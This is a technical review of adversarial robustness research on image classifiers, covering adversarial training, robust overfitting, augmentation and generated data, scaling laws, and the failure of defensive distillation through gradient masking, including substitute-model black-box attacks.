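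The network also has to be large. A robust classifier's boundary must stay clear of a small box around each image, so it can be much more complicated than a boundary that only separates the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every input, even though they could learn the task from clean images. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network ten times wider. It classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 45.8%.

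Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation, because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Why the 2018 audit found no masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner audited nine defenses and found no obfuscated gradients in two of them, adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training. Their attacks left the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 47% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, which did not contradict the original claim. Cascade adversarial training trains a second network partly on adversarial examples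 computed for a first one. Its robust accuracy was only about 15% at the smaller budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense works, but there was other evidence that the gradients were informative. In the original measurements, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps, so following the gradient for longer found more adversarial examples. Attacks were also weaker when the attacker knew less about the network. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% on those computed on an ordinary network. Masked gradients often reverse these orderings because they hinder the attacks that depend most on the gradient.

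Later attacks have changed the figure only slightly. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists the network's accuracy as 44.04% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

The audit cautioned that earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training only on changes limited per pixel gives limited protection under other measures of distance. The protection can also closely follow the training budget. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack's budget passed that value.

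Protection against other kinds of change is weak as well. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, adversarial training barely changed the average error on blur, noise and weather. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) attributes this to the distance between the corrupted images and the training data, and recommends combining adversarial training with an augmentation such as AugMix, which also produces images further from the originals. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that state-of-the-art models are also vulnerable to rotations and translations. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes how it looks, but it can change single pixels along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so a per-pixel budget does not cover it.

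### Robust overfitting

Deep networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy under PGD on new images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

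This effect, robust overfitting, also appeared on three other datasets and with changes measured in the 2-norm. It was most severe on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 dropped from 37.3% to 14.5% when Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released networks.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside some training images (here 1,000), testing the network on them during training, and keeping the weights that do best. With that change alone, plain PGD adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method with a different loss that had seemed clearly better. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the progress newer algorithms had reported up to then.

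They then tried standard methods for reducing overfitting on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, for which early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Cutout ended training at 51.2% and MixUp at 50.9%. Even their best checkpoints, chosen using the test set, reached only 53.3% and 53.7%. Adding 500,000 unlabeled images, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier, raised the best result to 59.8%.

This was puzzling because augmentation is normally an easy substitute for more data, yet here more data helped by more than six points and augmentation did almost nothing. Several other groups found the same. Only the newer augmentations failed, though. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that a larger network reached a robust accuracy of 42.27% with no augmentation and 53.66% with Pad and Crop, the usual method of adding a four-pixel border to an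 image and cutting out a random piece of the original size.

### Weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, solved the puzzle by combining augmentation with weight averaging. During training, the program keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training is unchanged and never uses the averaged weights θ′, which serve only as the finished network. With τ = 0.999, each new set of weights contributes a thousandth of the average, and older contributions fade over roughly a thousand steps. Others had already shown that averaging improves robustness, but with Pad and Crop it raised the larger network's robust accuracy only from 53.66% to 54.44%.

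The newer augmentations gained much more. With averaging in both cases, MixUp added 0.91 points of robust accuracy over Pad and Crop, and CutMix added 3.06, reaching 57.50%. Cutout and two related methods that paste or blank out patches also gave clear improvements. These figures come from AutoAttack combined with a further attack that targets each wrong class. With a network of 267 million weights, CutMix reached 60.07% without external data; the previous best was 57.14%. Clean accuracy also rose on the larger networks. On a ResNet-18, however, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.55 points, so a small network may have too little capacity to benefit fully.

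CutMix's lead is surprising because, used alone, it makes an ordinarily trained network easier to attack. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust networks depend on fine local detail. A pasted patch leaves the detail inside and outside it intact, whereas MixUp overlays two images everywhere. Consistent with this, CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, while MixUp worked best when one image barely showed through the other. Inverting the colors or reducing the number of brightness levels was harmful. The explanation is still a hypothesis because no experiment isolated the effect of local detail from the other differences between these methods.

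Their explanation of why averaging needs augmentation has stronger evidence. If a network's output varies roughly linearly with small changes to its weights, averaging the weights of several snapshots from one training run has about the same effect as averaging their predictions. Averaging predictions helps when the snapshots are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Snapshots trained with CutMix met both conditions. Without averaging, robust accuracy stayed nearly flat late in training, and three snapshots taken 2,000 steps apart scored 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. Yet on the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made on average 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

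With Pad and Crop, robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse, and a long average includes them. Pad and Crop therefore did best with τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than a hundred steps, while CutMix kept improving up to the longest average tested. Rebuffi and colleagues also combined the predictions of two networks trained separately from scratch, which gained 1.25 points with Pad and Crop and 3.82 points with CutMix.

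So the earlier experiments were right about single snapshots, since the best snapshot with CutMix is not much better than the best one with Pad and Crop. But CutMix keeps a long series of snapshots close to the peak, and a researcher who selects only the best one loses that benefit.

### Augmentation without averaging

Two years later, *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* (Li and Spratling, ICLR 2023) showed that augmentation can improve adversarial training without weight averaging. The paper distinguishes an augmentation's diversity, the variety of images it produces, from its hardness, how difficult those images are to learn. More diversity tended to improve both clean and robust accuracy. More hardness improved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, up to a point after which both declined. Li and Spratling therefore designed a more varied way of cropping, Cropshift,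 and combined it with changes to color and shape and random erasing. On its own, this scheme matched the best methods of the time for suppressing robust overfitting, and with weight averaging it could exceed them.

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) trained with the scheme and found that the best and last snapshots differed by less than one percentage point on every measure, compared with the 8.2-point drop in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed. The limit on hardness also helps explain the earlier failures. Adversarial training already makes images harder to learn, and *AROID* (2023) points out that augmentation that is too hard for the network to fit lowers robust accuracy even while it reduces overfitting. The right amount depends on the network and the training settings, so *AROID*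 trains a second model to choose the augmentation for each image.

Augmentation may stop helping when data is plentiful. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested a range of augmentations together with a million computer-generated images, and none gave higher robust accuracy than the common baseline. They suggest that the value of augmentation may depend on implementation. Alternatively, elaborate augmentation may mostly make up for a shortage of images, which the generated images had already relieved.

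### Training on generated images

Augmentation is inherently limited because the altered copies tend to stay close to the training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* took 10,000 images made by each of MixUp, Cutout and CutMix, searched CIFAR-10 for the real photograph most similar to each, and found that it was usually a training image. For real photographs from outside the dataset, the closest matches were well spread between the training and test images, which suggests that outside photographs fill gaps that altered copies leave.

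A generative model can fill some of the same gaps. The researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, on only the CIFAR-10 training images. It could then produce any number of new pictures that were not copies of the originals. Adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images reached 63.58% robust accuracy, and adding CutMix raised that to 64.20%. In a follow-up led by Sven Gowal, the same group used 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%.

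Wang and colleagues used a newer, better generator. With 50 million generated images and a network of the same size, they reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 93.25%, about four and a half points higher than in Gowal's experiment. Much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training in 2017 could therefore be recovered, but only with a thousand times as many images as the original 50,000 training images.

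*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal for the classifier, alongside the images it generates. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Scaling laws and a comparison with people

How far could this continue? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict it with scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's loss to the resources spent on training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. One of their formulas is

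L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match real ones statistically, so better generators lower the loss that no amount of data can remove. The fitted formula predicted results reasonably well for two generators that had played no part in the fitting.

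The formulas showed that earlier work had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, nearly a percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a much larger network on 300 million distinct generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

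Even with perfect generated images, the formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's largest run. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. An extrapolation this far from one type of network on one small dataset can easily be wrong by a large factor, but it still makes a strong case that the existing method needs better algorithms, not just more computers.

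To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, labeled the attacked versions. On average, the people were right on about 64% of these images, roughly 25 points less than on the clean originals. Assuming that the people and GPT-4 would also have been right on every image the network classified correctly, accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

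The team judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid because they no longer recognizably showed the labeled object. Some were ambiguous, but for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had made the image look passably like something else. Excluding the 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

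Three members of the research team are a very small sample, and the close match between their 90.46% and the predicted plateau could be partly luck. The invalid images are stronger evidence, and they show that changes to tiny photographs at 8/255 are sometimes large enough to mislead people too. The images also suggest that the network's gradients carry real information, because an attack that follows them can produce a recognizable object of the wrong class. That would be hard to explain if the gradients were masked.

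### Benchmark standings in 2026

The main steps on CIFAR-10 are as follows. All figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in some cases combined with the further attack mentioned above. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width factor.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
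| PGD adversarial training (2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| With early stopping (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| With CutMix and weight averaging (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 87.25 | 60.07 |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| With 50 million from a better generator (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| With 300 million generated images (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

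The later results also used larger networks, so the training methods account for only part of the gains in the table. The three rows with WideResNet-70-16 are more directly comparable, and among them the generated images account for more than ten points.

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still leads the ranking; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists it first on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of the clean accuracy that robust models give up, counted 98 robust models in this category, none newer than 2024. The ranking covers only models that someone has entered, so a better one may exist. Still, the listed record has stood for two years, while AI systems advanced rapidly in most other respects.

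On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, and the leading models are large networks of newer designs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) looked at the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025. Seven were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller versions of these, or models built on them. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation, so the old doubts about adversarial training at this scale no longer hold.

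MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 than the leader on RobustBench. It adds a filtering operation to the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, and it invites attacks designed for particular defenses so that nobody can win by fitting a defense to AutoAttack. An attack designed for MeanSparse replaces the derivative of the filtering operation with a more useful one and lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. Adding the same operation to another network first appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the figure then fell to 68.94%. Another defense adds a component based on differential equations to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the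 attacker also transferred adversarial examples from the original network.

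## Defensive distillation and the substitute-model attack

Defensive distillation trains one network on the probabilities produced by another, which makes the finished network so confident that its gradients vanish. At first it seemed to cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, but in 2016 a slightly modified version of that attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. The same year, a group that included several of the defense's inventors bypassed it without using the distilled network's gradients, and coined the term gradient masking. By comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 lost less than two percentage points of robust accuracy when attacks improved.

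### Teacher, temperature and student

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, which carry more information than labels alone. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which teaches the small network that the two digits look alike. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the procedure as a defense, with both networks the same size.

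The method relies on a temperature T, a constant that divides the logits inside the softmax:

Fᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
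2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Classify new images with the student at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the student from fitting the training images too tightly, and the high temperature to make it less sensitive to small changes. They supported the second point with the derivative of a probability with respect to pixel j:

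∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

If the logits stay fixed, raising T shrinks this derivative. Papernot and colleagues believed the effect would survive the return to T = 1 because the weights do not change in that step, but they acknowledged that this intuition needed further analysis. They also noted that a perfectly trained student would reproduce the teacher, so any advantage the student has must come from imperfect training.

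Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the others, then changes the highest-ranked ones, up to a limit of 112. They ran it on 100 handwritten digits and 100 CIFAR-10 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on the digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

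Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on the digits rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack's limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of a digit image. Most attempts therefore seem to have reached the limit, so the average doesn't measure how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

### Why the logits grow

The argument from the derivative treats the logits as fixed, but training changes them. In step 1, the loss is low only if the teacher gives the correct class a probability near 1, and the softmax is computed from the logits divided by T. The teacher therefore learns logits about T times as large as it otherwise would, and the student learns to match them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that on the digits the mean size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network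 and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. During training, the division by T cancels this growth, but step 4 removes the division and leaves the logits large.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the student's logit for the correct one is 500 higher than its logit for the other. The softmax divides the logits by T, so at T = 100 the gap is 5 and the correct class gets a probability of 0.993. At T = 1 the gap is still 500, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 10^(−217).

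The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Both entries of this gradient are about 10^(−217) in size, so 32-bit arithmetic stores them as zero. Backpropagation multiplies by these zeros, which makes the gradient zero at every pixel. The softmax has saturated like the sigmoid in the earlier example with the factor of 1000, except that here training produced the factor.

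Papernot and colleagues had measured the effect themselves. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10^(−40) for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother. But shrinking every entry of a gradient by the same factor gives no protection in itself, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the entries, and a ranking of pixels depends only on the entries' relative sizes. In exact arithmetic, a gradient of 10^(−40) would work as well for these attacks as one of 0.01.

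### Repairing the attack

Papernot and colleagues had argued that knowing about the distillation would help an attacker little, since it was "not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack by working out why it failed, and found a separate cause for each of two versions.

The version of the attack that Papernot and colleagues ran on distilled networks used derivatives of the probabilities, which vanish. An earlier version used derivatives of the logits, which do not vanish, but it treated all changes in the logits as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class with a probability of practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. The attack might therefore reject a useful pixel because changing it also raised the logit of a class that had almost no chance of being predicted. Distillation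 made these irrelevant changes about T times larger.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and used derivatives of the resulting probabilities. This restored usable gradients without changing the network's decisions. They also ranked pixels by a difference of derivatives instead of a product, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against digit classifiers distilled at T = 100, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

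Against an undistilled network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels than against a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner point out that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Distillation's original advantage was gone, but the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker.

They followed this with a broader study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. These look for a small change that also minimizes

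f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

where t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The inner part is the amount by which the strongest other class leads t. It becomes negative once t is ahead, and κ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. Because f uses differences between logits, large logits do not make its gradient vanish. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on both digits and CIFAR-10, whether they limited the number of changed pixels, the straight-line distance or the largest change to any pixel.

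Distillation still meant that the attacks had to make slightly larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the largest pixel change rose from 0.013 to 0.023 when the attacker aimed for a random wrong class. That increase is proportionally large, but 0.023 is still below the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. On the digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made the older attack fail more and more often, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack was uncorrelated with temperature (correlation −0.05).

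In a second test, Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary digit network, without using the distilled network's gradients. They raised κ, which controls how far the wrong class must lead, to produce examples with a wide margin. At κ = 40, the distilled network also misclassified practically all of these examples. Transfer between two ordinary networks reached that level at κ = 20, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

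FGSM failed on distilled networks because of zero gradients, as expected, but it still failed after the logits were divided by T. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain this. Saturation therefore accounts for most of the failed attacks, but perhaps not all of them.

### Attacking through a substitute

FGSM did work on distilled networks when the attacker computed the adversarial examples on a different model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a black-box attack that needs only the labels the target outputs. The paper used the term gradient masking for defenses that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". One example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image and therefore has no gradient to follow. Attackers could already fool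 such a classifier with adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of it. Papernot and colleagues argued that gradient masking is flawed in general, because an attacker can observe a model's outputs to find the directions in which it is sensitive.

The attacker begins with a few images, such as ten of each digit, and submits them to the target to get labels. They train their own network, the substitute, on those images and labels. They then make a new image from each existing one:

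x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the class the target gave to x, F_c is the substitute's probability for that class, and λ is a step size, typically 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them show where the target's decision boundary is. The attacker submits these images to the target too, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeats the process.

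This is also a form of data augmentation, used here for an attack. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Submitting random noise did not work, because the substitutes learned nothing useful from the target's answers. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker runs FGSM on it and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data without revealing the model. They uploaded a set of handwritten digits, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Their substitute was right on only 81.20% of test digits, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on it. A second substitute started from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was right on 67.00% of test digits, and 78.72% of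 its adversarial examples transferred to MetaMind's classifier.

The attack also worked on digit classifiers that the researchers had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. After 800 queries, the Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google classifier 88.94%. All these figures are for a perturbation budget of 0.3, which is very large for photographs, though people can still read digits altered by that much.

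FGSM largely failed against networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 when it used the network's own gradients, but it succeeded at every temperature when it used those of a substitute. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the substitute learns from the same labels either way. The substitute is trained without distillation, so its gradients do not vanish. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking. It also mentions a later version by Papernot and a colleague that was meant to fix the numerical instability.

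### Direct and transferred attacks on adversarial training

Papernot and colleagues ran the same comparison on digit networks trained on FGSM examples, with new examples computed after every batch. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Direct attacks use the network's own gradient, and transferred attacks use the substitute's.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
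|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

An attacker with full access can also train a substitute, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transferred one. If an attack using the network's own gradient succeeds less often than one using a substitute's, the first attack must be missing some adversarial examples. For the network trained at 0.15, an evaluator using only direct FGSM would have estimated robust accuracy to be about 57% at a budget of 0.4. The transferred attack shows that it was at most about 29%.

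At a training budget of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.4, the network's own gradient becomes more effective for the attack than the substitute's, as it should be for a network without masking. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the same order. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against very small changes only flattens the network around each image, which masks the gradient, while training against larger changes can also stop the black-box attack. They recommended that future work concentrate on larger changes.

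This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The results at a training budget of 0.15 do show masking, but the high success rates are not surprising, because both attack budgets were at least twice the training budget. The results at 0.3 show only that FGSM, the attack used in training, rarely worked at that budget. An attack with more steps might have done better. A transferred attack can also fail because the substitute is a poor copy of the target. It is therefore good evidence of masking when a transferred attack succeeds more often than a direct one, but masking is still possible when the direct attack succeeds more often. Transferred attacks were later found to be stronger than direct ones on ImageNet models trained on single-step attacks, too.

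### Saturation without a defense

Neural networks can saturate without distillation, and two studies from 2025 found that this saturation caused errors in current evaluations. One is the study of ballot-reading classifiers by Mahmood and colleagues, described earlier. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 bubbles tested. A smaller convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the 500 empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on these images.

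In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient degrades in two stages as the gap between the top two logits grows. Once the gap passes about 17, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. If that class is the correct one, its entry in the gradient becomes zero, while the entries for other classes may remain nonzero. The gradient then still points toward raising the wrong classes' logits but no longer toward lowering the correct one's, so its direction can be wrong. Once the gap reaches roughly 87 to 103, depending on how the hardware handles the smallest numbers, the other probabilities also become zero, and so does the whole gradient. In the earlier example of a ballot mark with a zero gradient, the gap was 97.8.

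Mahmood and colleagues point out that a faster, less precise number format that graphics processors use for convolutions can make the problem worse, but turning that format off would have made training about ten times slower. Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably fix the problem either, because the gradient can vanish again at later steps.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied how much such errors distort measurements of robust accuracy. Their remedy generalizes dividing by T. At every step of PGD, they divide the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiply them by a number t before computing the cross-entropy loss. The attacker therefore does not need to know whether or how the defender inflated the logits.

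Yu and colleagues choose t to maximize c · (1 − p), where c is the total scaling factor and p is the probability of the top class after scaling. The main part of the gradient is proportional to this product while the image is still classified correctly. The product is small if c is too small, and it vanishes if c is too large because p approaches 1. With only two classes, the best t is about 1.28, so the gap after scaling is always about 1.28, whether the network's own gap is 5 or 500.

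Rescaling made a large difference for one of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at a budget of 8/255, the network by Atzmon and colleagues whose large logits had already weakened the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack. PGD with ordinary cross-entropy left this network with 79.12% robust accuracy. Rescaling lowered that to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% under the full AutoAttack. For the other 14 networks, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points.

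Yu and colleagues also attribute these smaller differences to floating-point errors, but their results give reason for doubt. A loss that is a plain difference of logits involves no exponentials, so it avoids these errors, yet it gave a weaker attack than ordinary cross-entropy on three of the 14 networks. They suggest that it is weaker because it ignores most of the logits. If so, the choice of loss matters for reasons other than rounding. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class, which could explain part of the improvement on networks whose logits were never very large.

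## Single-step training and TRADES: masking that arises during training

In the distilled and ballot-reading networks, the gradient vanished because the logits had grown too large. Adversarial training can mask a gradient of ordinary size by making it point toward changes that do little harm, so the attack used in training fails while other attacks succeed. Training against a single gradient step is especially prone to this, but TRADES, a popular method that trains against ten steps, sometimes has the same problem. Augmenting with adversarial examples carries this risk because the network's weights determine both the altered images and the network's answers to them.

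### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss on an FGSM image:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible enough network can make this loss small in two very different ways. Either no change within the budget causes a high loss, and the network is robust:

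L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

Or harmful changes exist, but the gradient leads the single step away from them:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training program can't distinguish it from real robustness because the program computes only the left-hand side.

A single pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and the loss on the original image is 0.1. Brightening the pixel raises the loss for the first 0.001 and then lowers it, down to 0.05 at the edge of the budget. Darkening the pixel lowers the loss for the first 0.001 and then raises it steeply, up to 3 at the edge. At the original image, the gradient points toward brightening, so FGSM brightens the pixel by 0.03 and reaches a loss of 0.05, although darkening it by the same amount would have given a loss of 3.

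Two steps of 0.015 do no better, because the first brightens the pixel and the second follows the new gradient back to the original value. A random first step has a better chance because it may darken the pixel by 0.015. The gradient at that point favors more darkening, and one further step reaches the loss of 3.

### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet using a single-step attack, with perturbations of up to 16/256, or about 0.063. The attack is a variant of FGSM that moves an image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Multi-step attacks still fooled this network, but they transferred poorly between networks. Kurakin and colleagues had therefore expected the network to resist attackers who could not see its weights.

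The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. All the attacks use the same total budget.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps, own gradient | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

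The direct single-step attack barely raised the trained network's error rate above its rate on clean images. An attack computed on a different network raised it more, the same sign of masking seen in the substitute-model experiments. Using half the allowed perturbation for a random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%.

A random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary network, so an improvement alone doesn't prove masking. But on the adversarially trained network, the improvement was 38 percentage points, and the random step worked better than a first step along the gradient, which means that the gradient close to the image was a less useful direction than a random one. An Inception ResNet v2 network trained in the same way had a milder form of the problem. The transferred attack again beat the direct one, by 31.0% to 21.4%, but two gradient steps (41.6%)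 beat the random-step attack (37.5%).

The loss surface had become sharply curved around each image. It had not simply gone flat, since the average size of the gradient was 0.17 in the trained Inception v3, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one. The single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on the trained network, compared with 19% on the ordinary one.

Single-step training made the FGSM attack itself weaker. Tramèr and colleagues took FGSM examples made on the trained network and tried them on an undefended Inception v4, which misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had merely learned to recognize the kind of change that FGSM makes, its examples should have fooled Inception v4 about as often as the ordinary network's did.

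### Ensemble adversarial training

To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which uses a few pretrained networks alongside the one being trained. For each batch, the program randomly picks one of these networks, computes single-step adversarial examples on it and replaces half of the images with them. The pretrained networks' weights stay fixed, so training can't weaken the examples computed on them.

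This made transferred attacks less effective. Tramèr and colleagues ran 20 attacks computed on networks that had played no part in training and recorded the highest error rate. For Inception v3, that rate fell from 40.8% after ordinary single-step training to 34.0% after training with two finished networks, and for Inception ResNet v2 it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. Inception v3's error rate on clean images rose slightly, from 22.0% to 23.6%.

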